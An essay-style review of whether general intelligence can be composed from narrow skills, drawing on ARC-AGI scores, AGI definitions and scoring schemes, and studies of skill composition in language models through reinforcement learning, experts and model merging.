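In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis uses an analogy to Turing-completeness to argue that general intelligence is all or nothing. A computing system is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A system that just misses this standard can never run some programs, so it isn't almost universal. Ruthenis thinks that a mind, likewise, either can quickly work out how to act in any environment, without much trial and error, or it can't. The change to general intelligence might be hard to see at first, because the new general part of the mind could start with little computing power and seldom be in control.

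Ruthenis uses language models, as they were in 2023, to show how a system could seem general without being so. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word. Ruthenis suggests that the model has something like a module for arithmetic with an empty slot for a variable's name, and that more abstract modules above it, such as those for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning, also have slots. On this account, the model can fill the slots in a huge number of ways, but only training can give it a new module.

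The first reader to reply pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, for instance, is Turing-complete, though it is only a row of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. There is no higher threshold beyond Turing-completeness. If general intelligence is similar, some neural networks may have crossed its threshold by 1995, with only gradual improvement since. The same reader noted that mathematics, planning, strategy games and language had all once seemed to need a core of generality, but had each turned out to be decomposable.

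#### What the ARC-AGI results add

The designers of the ARC-AGI tests try to give solvers problems they have not met before. In ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to another grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry in 2025 scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the best entry in 2026 scored 91.25%.

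Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its later report on GPT-6 Astra, and the articles by OpenAI and Faisal.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Minimal set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
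| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | not given |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Gradual improvement could produce a rise from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, even though such a rise looks like the crossing of a threshold. Suppose a game takes 20 correct conclusions in a row. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of such games, while a model that is right 99% of the time will finish 82%. The minimal set-up also produced several scores in the middle of the range, which fits an ability that comes in degrees at least as well as one that a model either has or lacks.

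Other results count against some of the critics' more specific claims. Ruthenis saw no scientific breakthroughs from language models in 2023, and Roitblat wrote in 2025 that current models could not solve problems that have no known answer and need a new insight. Since then, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Anthropic's Claude. Roitblat also argues that people do the hardest part when they formulate a problem. The proofs don't count against this claim, because mathematicians had formulated both problems long before. The ARC Prize Foundation seems to see a similar gap in AI's abilities, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

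The scores are harder to interpret as evidence about the composition hypothesis. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that combines many parts. For the grid puzzles, several agents independently write and test programs, and another component checks and revises their answers. For the games, each agent tests guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The entry scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results. But all the agents run on a 176-billion-parameter language model, which is not a narrow part.

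*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers a better test because its program, AlexNot, has no neural network. AlexNot's pattern-matchers contain some basic knowledge about the world and guide a search for the short program that best explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network that won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

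Narrow parts and a simple search can solve some puzzles that nobody prepared them for. This is modest support, because 13% is far below the best scores and the designers chose the pattern-matchers with these puzzles in mind. The novelty objection still rules out any version of the composition hypothesis that relies on a fixed stock of skills. But it doesn't show that whatever produces new skills must itself be general, and AlexNot is a small example of a system that produces them without being general.

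### What a passed test proves

Roitblat also objects to how people use tests as evidence of general intelligence. They often reason that a system with general intelligence would pass a certain test, that this system passed, and that it therefore has general intelligence. This is a fallacy, because the system may have passed without general intelligence.

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass, but only by looking up answers that people had written. Roitblat describes a similar way to pass ARC-AGI. Developers could generate every grid that fits the test's basic concepts, pay people to label the rules each one might illustrate, and have the machine report the labels.

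Nobody could do this for all possible grids, because there are 10^900 of the largest size alone. But a system can do fairly well without covering every grid. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The 2025 winner scored 24%, though on a different set of puzzles. A model this small is unlikely to be good at much else.

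The best reply is that a passed test can be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass a test 90% of the time. If a narrow system would pass 30% of the time, then a pass raises the chance that the system is general to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If a narrow system would pass only 3% of the time, the same calculation gives 88%. The value of a test therefore depends on how hard it is for a narrow system to pass. Hidden puzzles, varied tasks and limits on how much developers can adapt a system to the test all make passing harder for such a system.

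The objection also matters less under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which doesn't depend on how a system works. But researchers would still need evidence that the system does well in a wide range of environments, and a single kind of puzzle can't provide that.

Failures can also be misread. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% on the public games looked like a lack of ability until OpenAI changed what information the model retained.

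Even if a test shows that a system is general, the composition hypothesis also requires that its parts be narrow, which the score doesn't show. Frieder's entry could score 100% on every ARC-AGI test even if the language model supplied all the generality. To rule this out, researchers would have to test each component separately, including the selector, on tasks unlike the ones it was built for.

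## Whether a complete list of abilities adds up to general intelligence

One kind of puzzle can't show that a system is general, so some researchers test many abilities instead. They list the abilities that make up human intelligence and score a system on each one. A system with full marks would have general intelligence if the list is complete and having every ability on it is enough for general intelligence, but both conditions are open to doubt.

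### Ten abilities from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of "narrow" abilities at the bottom. But these narrow abilities include induction, which is useful for far too many tasks to be narrow in the sense of the composition hypothesis.

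Ten broad abilities are worth 10% each, and 100% is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | understanding documents, clear prose | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
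| Working memory | holding and changing information | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

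GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, an example of the jagged profile. In one of the memory tests, a system has to summarise the ending of a novel that the user showed it the day before. A model that has to relearn its context in every conversation can't do this.

These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition describes tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, though two graders might disagree about the total. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had tried Astra on some of them. It also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. For instance, OpenAI has announced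 a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but says that an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra only formalised and checked it.

Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, expects the remaining gaps to close fairly soon. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) forecasts a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

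#### What the list leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that the list is exhaustive, and they deliberately omit touch and physical skill, for instance. A less obvious gap comes from factor analysis, the method behind the theory, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people do well or badly. Like the correlations behind *g*, it would miss an ability that every healthy adult had to the same degree.

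*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the fixed list stops a developer from waiting to see what a system is good at and then counting only those abilities. But the same paper notes that breadth on this list means covering ten domains, which is different from coping with new conditions.

A system might have every ability on a complete list and still lack general intelligence if it can't combine them. Ten separate programs, each perfect at one ability, would get full marks on any test that needs a single ability, even if a person had to combine their work. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests partly avoid this problem because many need several abilities at once. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory. However, ten abilities can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a practical set of tests can include only some of them.

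### Google DeepMind's faculties

Burnell and colleagues' framework deals more directly with how abilities combine. It starts with eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, because the basic ones overlap and build on one another, and because testers also need to know how well a system uses several together. They cite the work behind process overlap theory in support. For example, comforting a friend who has failed an exam takes perception to notice the friend's mood, memory of what the exam meant to them, and enough self-control not to start with advice.

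By adding the composites, Burnell and colleagues in effect accept that good scores on the parts don't guarantee a good score on the whole. If testers have to measure the whole separately, the eight basic scores are mainly useful for explaining why a system fails. Two composites are also very few. If a system were excellent at geometry problems but very bad at planning a wedding, a single score for problem solving would average the two results.

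To test a system, researchers give it a wide range of tasks that it can't have seen in training. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They then calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperformed. The result is a profile of ten percentages, with no total score.

One profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. Even if every two faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system that lags behind humans in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This conclusion is too strong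 if lagging means scoring below the median, because nearly everyone does so in at least one faculty.

The framework has no results for real systems yet, and about half of the tests it needs are missing or inadequate. When Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026, they named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the largest gaps, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

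#### Whether tools should count

Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons for testing the whole system, including its tools. Developers often don't disclose how a system works, its components may be impossible to separate, and a test of the model alone wouldn't show how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score reflects its ability to search rather than its memory.

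Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness, such as keeping an entire project in working memory because it can't store anything for longer. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks, so it creates an illusion of generality.

Under the composition hypothesis, a combination should use one part to make up for weakness in another. For example, a person with a poor memory who keeps a good diary can still run a business. The useful part of Hendrycks and colleagues' objection is the prediction that the workaround will fail on long projects. Researchers can test this by giving AI systems long projects, without taking their tools away.

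A sensible compromise is to report both results. ARC Prize now does this for its games, giving one score for its minimal set-up and another for a set-up with the developer's own memory features. The minimal set-up allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, and the fuller one better reflects what a user would get.

### How the averaging rule decides the result

Anyone who wants a single number from ten scores must choose a way to combine them. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 1% on the tenth. The three usual kinds of mean give very different answers:

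arithmetic: (9 × 100 + 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 90%

geometric: (100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 63%

harmonic: 10 ÷ (9/100 + 1/1) ≈ 9%

The arithmetic mean adds the scores, so nine good ones outweigh a bad one. The geometric mean multiplies them, so a very low score reduces the result much more. The harmonic mean adds up one divided by each score, and the 1% score contributes more than ten times as much to that sum as the other nine combined.

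The choice also determines which system comes first and what its developers should work on:

| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| All ten abilities at 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The uneven system in the first row scores far higher than the balanced one on the arithmetic mean, slightly lower on the geometric mean and far lower on the harmonic mean. Raising its worst ability to 10% hardly changes its arithmetic mean but makes its harmonic mean nearly six times as high.

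Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but acknowledge its faults. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its performance, and say that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among many.

### Fourati's coherence measure

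Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate ability in every essential area, and that strength in one shouldn't offset failure in another. The measure uses a formula that includes all three means as special cases. For *n* abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, only the worst score counts. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one value. The system with nine scores of 100% and one of 1% would get about 56%.

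Fourati applied this to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, using a total of 58% for GPT-5:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

So GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by one rule and less than a quarter of the way by another, on nearly the same evidence. The results differ mainly because it scored zero for memory storage. When Fourati simulates raising that score to 30%, the arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

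The low figures also depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with a millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its overall score to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so this part of the result mostly reflects the replacement value rather than GPT-5's ability.

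How a list divides abilities matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities, with GPT-5 at 0% and 40%. If they had treated memory as one ability with a score of 20%, the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores would be about 55%, with no change to the system. Dividing abilities more finely lowers scores. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but 0% on one of its five components, working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the components, reasoning falls to 19% with Hendrycks and colleagues' weights and to about 5% without them. Fourati concludes that even 24% may be too generous. But almost any mind would score badly by this method if testers divided its abilities finely enough to find some zeros.

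That includes human minds. A blind adult with full marks in everything except visual processing would get 90% by the arithmetic mean, but 25% by the geometric mean and about 38% on Fourati's measure. The last two scores are clearly wrong as measures of the person's general intelligence. Fourati could reply that sight isn't essential, because touch and hearing can replace much of what it provides. That is true, but someone would then have to decide which abilities are essential before using the formula, which provides no way to make that decision.

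Fourati offers some support from other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, the Pro version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another version about 10%, both closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems, close to its 7%. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, since a puzzle designer can lower every score by writing harder puzzles.

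No value of *p* is likely to suit every task. A viewer needs both sight and hearing to follow a film, so the weaker sense limits how much they can follow. But a system can find the date of a battle by either remembering it or looking it up, so its success depends on whichever ability is stronger. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully describe general intelligence and recommends looking at the whole curve of results.

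### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than the choice of mean:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and no definitive way to sort them into types or decide how much each should count.
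3. A system can be very good with some of them and very bad with others.
4. Therefore, any single score depends on choices that another reasonable person could make differently.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any method of scoring intelligence, an equally plausible method would give a very different score. Using people as the standard doesn't solve this, because it favours what people happen to be good at. Humans would do badly on a test designed by dolphins that emphasised communicating by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman strengths with mistakes that few people would make. So neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

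The second premise is hard to deny, and Hendrycks and colleagues' remarks about their weights support it. But the conclusion still allows many comparisons. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it scores higher with any positive weights and any of Fourati's values of *p* above minus infinity. Disagreement about weights matters only when each system is better at something. GPT-6 Astra was stronger than Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and weaker in software engineering, so the question of which is more intelligent overall may have no answer.

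A scale is also less arbitrary if abilities rise and fall together, since most sets of weights will then rank systems in a similar order. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found strong correlations between AI systems' capabilities and the computing power used to train them. These links may be weakening. In the four benchmarks that Krakauer studied, the main dimension explained 15 times as much of the variation among earlier models as the second one did. After reasoning models appeared, it explained only 1.8 times as much, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026).

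A single number can be useful even if it is partly arbitrary. The inflation rate, for example, depends on which basket of goods statisticians choose. Epoch AI rates models on a single capabilities index, where GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The index is convenient for tracking progress over time but less useful for comparing models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and their ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

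How much to trust such a number depends on what it predicts. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* distinguishes between using a score to describe past results and using it to predict performance on something new, and says that prediction needs separate evidence. It reports that language models ranked differently by their answers to human psychological tests than by their behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

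Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also affects the definition of AGI as matching a typical person at most cognitive tasks, because "most" depends on how we count tasks. If translating from each of 100 languages into each of the others is a separate task, there are 9,900 translation tasks, and a translation program could be better than a typical person at nearly all of them. If all translation is one task, the same program has matched people at only one task. A developer who wants to reach AGI by combining narrow abilities therefore needs to say what counts as a task before anyone can tell how many abilities are enough.

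## Combining skills inside one trained model

A developer who connects separate programs has to make them share information. With a language model, the developer has much less of this work to do, because all the model's skills are in one set of numbers and use the same internal format. Language models are therefore well suited to testing a basic part of the composition hypothesis, that a system with skills A and B can do a task that needs both.

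### From the compositionality gap to Skill-Mix

The first results were discouraging. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and the models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this compositionality gap as the proportion of examples in which a model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not straight from x to g(f(x)). For instance, a model might know which country a park is in and that country's capital, but fail to name the capital when given only the park. The gap also appeared in newer models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

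Dziri and colleagues' *Faith and Fate* (2023) found similar failures on longer problems. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, although it could multiply single digits and add.

Arora and Goyal reached a more hopeful conclusion. Language models get predictably better at predicting text as they grow and train on more of it. From this regularity, Arora and Goyal derived that competence at combinations of skills should appear at about the same scale as competence at the single skills. Yu and colleagues found some support for the theory with their Skill-Mix test, in which GPT-4 did reasonably well at writing short texts that used five skills at once. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reported that smaller models became better at combining four or five skills after being fine-tuned, or trained further, on texts that combined up to three.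 They improved even when the test used skills that were absent from those texts.

Since then, models have learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing down the name of the country splits the park question into two easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of a research-level mathematics test, no longer has the difficulties that models had in 2023. Models can clearly combine skills, so the disagreement is now about how they learn to do it.

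### Rewarding a model for composing functions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and gets a reward for each correct answer, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. Critics have argued that this only brings out answers the model could already produce. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can also teach a new skill.

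Researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another, func_15, puts quotation marks around each letter. To work out func_15(func_16("aab")), the model has to apply func_16 to get "ab" and then func_15 to get «a»«b». The functions exist nowhere else, so they could not have been in the model's earlier training data.

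In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues taught the single functions to Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They showed it each function's definition, collected its correct worked answers, and trained it on those answers with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function's name meant. In the second stage the model saw only the names. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had practised each tested function on its own, but never as part of a combination.

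They compared three kinds of training in the second stage. The first rewarded correct answers on single functions, and the second did the same for pairs of functions. The third, a supervised method called rejection fine-tuning, used the same pairs but trained the model on its own correct worked solutions instead of rewarding it.

| Functions to combine | Rewards on single functions | Rewards on pairs | Fine-tuning on pairs |
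|---|---|---|---|
| Two | below 25% | 64% | 15% |
| Three | near 0% | 27% | at most 2.6% |

The model rewarded on single functions reached about 90% on those functions, but it hardly learned to combine them. Rewards on pairs also helped with combinations longer than any in training, and accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions did not generalise well even to other pairs.

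Critics claim that rewards only make existing answers more likely. If so, the original model should catch up when it has enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving each model many attempts per problem. The original model caught up on problems with one or two functions. But with five functions, the rewarded model's lead grew from 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 after 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that training had added something, at least within any practical number of attempts.

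Rewarding the model on pairs of functions also changed its mistakes. Before, more than half its responses to three-function problems ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one of the functions. Afterwards none did, and the most common mistake, at 55%, was an error inside a single function. A model that got each function right 90% of the time and made no other mistakes would solve 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of these problems. This model solved 27%, which suggests that functions become harder inside a combination, perhaps because a function receives a longer or stranger string from the one before it than it did alone.

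Training a model to combine string functions also helped it with a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 14 from 2, 3 and 4 by calculating 2 × (3 + 4). A model with the basic arithmetic skills solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After it was rewarded for combining string functions, but not for Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. With four numbers, even the best model solved only about 6%. The skill of combining therefore carried over to a limited extent, and only when the model already had the basic skills for the new task.

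### Later results that agree and disagree

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) did not find the same effect. The model first learned to do arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers, and was then trained with rewards on problems in which each part used the previous part's answer. Rewards greatly improved its accuracy on problems with three to five parts if the earlier training had included some two-part problems, but did not help if it had covered only the separate skills.

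Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that could fit both results. A model learns from a reward only if it sometimes gets one. If its chance of solving a problem is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 8 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 5% of the time gets at least one reward on 34% of problems. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts gets one on only 0.08% of problems, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve by chance or habit, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had at least three parts.

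Qu tested this idea on three small language models. Some versions could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start improving. The two things to measure before training are therefore whether a model can carry out each step and whether it ever happens to combine them.

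Other work supports the claim that rewards can build something new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything it had practised. Rewards first made the single steps more reliable. The network then began compressing several steps into one valid step and reusing the result, much as Soar turns a solved subgoal into a rule. Rejection fine-tuning helped early but then stalled, partly because it produced many invalid shortcuts. On a task of simplifying logic circuits, rewards let a larger language model find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 before.

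The effect extends beyond invented symbols. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became a quantity in the next. Training on two-part problems made models of several sizes better at three-part ones. In *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on Countdown generalised to puzzles with more numbers. However, in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained with rewards could merge coding skills they had learned separately, but still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a simulated object repeats its path exactly.

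### Practising the parts or the whole

If a model needs some practice at combining skills, its developer has to decide how much of the training to devote to it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, compared two options using 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They started with a model trained on solutions that used three functions, then trained one copy further with rewards on single functions and another with rewards on groups of three. On unfamiliar combinations of four functions, the original model scored 4.8%, the copy trained on single functions 14.8%, and the copy trained on groups 42.6%.

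Models trained only on groups of three functions also became good at single functions, especially after the reward stage. When Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from that stage, practising those functions individually didn't restore performance on longer combinations, but practising combinations that included them did.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry with lists and other ways of storing data. One task starts with the list 1, 2, 3 and asks a model to insert a 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert a 5 at position 1. Positions count from 0, so the answer is 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single operations hardly helped with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.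 A small trial on requests that require several software tools at once gave a similar result.

Part of the reason is that errors add up. He and colleagues prove that

chance of failure ≤ *C* × *ε*

where *ε* is the model's average error on the single steps it practised, and *C* measures how poorly that practice covers the situations that come up in the full task. *C* is at least as large as the number of steps if the model has any chance of reaching them all without a mistake. In a task with 20 steps, a 1% error on each can therefore lead to failure up to 20% of the time, even if the practice was perfectly representative. The bound gets worse if one operation often leaves the data in a state that the model seldom saw in practice. It gives no guarantee at all when the model must bring together results from several branches, because single-step practice includes no such situation.

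Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, seem to recommend the opposite order. They asked a model questions that combined invented facts it had memorised with others it had to read. After supervised training on these combined questions, the model reached 90% accuracy on familiar patterns, such as asking for the job of someone's business partner, but only 18% on patterns with a type of relationship absent from the training questions. Training with rewards then helped much more if the model had first learned to answer from memory and from reading separately. The two studies differ on what supervised training should contain, but both found that the reward stage must include combinations.

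A model can also make its own combined examples. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had small networks solve easy problems, automatically joined the answers into solutions to harder ones, and trained the networks on the results. A network that was 99.4% accurate at crossing one room of a maze reached an average of 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. Small weaknesses at crossing one room cause much larger drops in accuracy on whole mazes, because the network has to get every room right.

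Correct parts can still give a wrong answer if the rule for joining them is wrong. Splitting 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then writing the results side by side, gives 33105 instead of 3405. Shin and colleagues could remove such cases from the training data. A third problem was harder to fix, because none of the combined examples included the kind of answer the network needed. In one task, the network had to find the longest run of identical symbols in a string. The combined examples never contained a longer run than their parts did, and accuracy fell almost to zero when a test string's run was three symbols longer.

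These experiments count against the simplest version of the composition hypothesis, in which a developer trains each skill separately and expects the whole to work. They also partly answer the selector problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two methods of solving equations, forwards from the start and backwards from the answer, each suited to one kind of problem. At first the model chose between them at random and solved 47% of the harder problems. When trained with rewards, it soon learned to match the method to the problem and reached 95.7%. A model that had learned only the forward method stayed below 60%. Training with rewards can therefore produce a good selector, but in this experiment it did not give the model a method it lacked.

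### Experts and merged models

Some models seem to be collections of specialists by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several blocks called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. This saves computation because the other experts don't run. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight, so a token has about 2 × 10^46 possible routes through the model.

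The experts aren't specialists in human tasks. Developers train them together with the router and usually encourage it to spread the work evenly, but they don't assign biology to one expert and law to another. Mistral AI's researchers found that Mixtral distributed work among its experts in nearly the same way for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. They found clearer patterns related to form, such as indentation in computer code. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported more specialisation by subject in their model OLMoE in 2024. Even so, an expert is one slice of one layer and couldn't answer a biology question on its own. The router is an example of a simple selector, but it doesn't choose between narrow abilities.

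Model merging is closer to what the composition hypothesis describes. A developer makes two copies of a model, fine-tunes one on task A and the other on task B, and adds both sets of changes to the original:

merged = base + (A − base) + (B − base)

The calculation applies to every parameter separately and needs no further training. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that a merged image classifier could keep nearly all the accuracy of two specialised ones. But changes can cancel out. If a parameter is 0.5 in the base model, 0.8 after training on law and 0.2 after training on medicine, it returns to 0.5 in the merged model. Simple addition also tends to fail for models that started from different random values, because parameters in the same position can have entirely different functions.

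A merged model that can do A and B may still be unable to do a task that needs both, for the reasons He and colleagues give. Merging does sometimes produce a model that can combine the two skills. In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues combined add-on parameters for mathematics with others for programming, and the merged model was better at solving word problems by writing code. However, each set of parameters was a small change to a language model that could already read the problems and had already been trained on material from both subjects. This shows that developers can combine specialised skills after training, but not that they can build a broad model by adding narrow ones together.

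### Arguments within a single model

Even a model with no separate experts might divide a problem between several points of view. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models do better partly because their long chains of thought simulate a discussion. The paper's title recalls Minsky's society of mind.

They collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models with the same origins. They used another language model to check each text for certain features of conversation, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a human rater's. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. On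 one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's text included an objection to its own earlier assumption about which molecule was involved, while the ordinary model's text contained no corrections and ended with the wrong answer.

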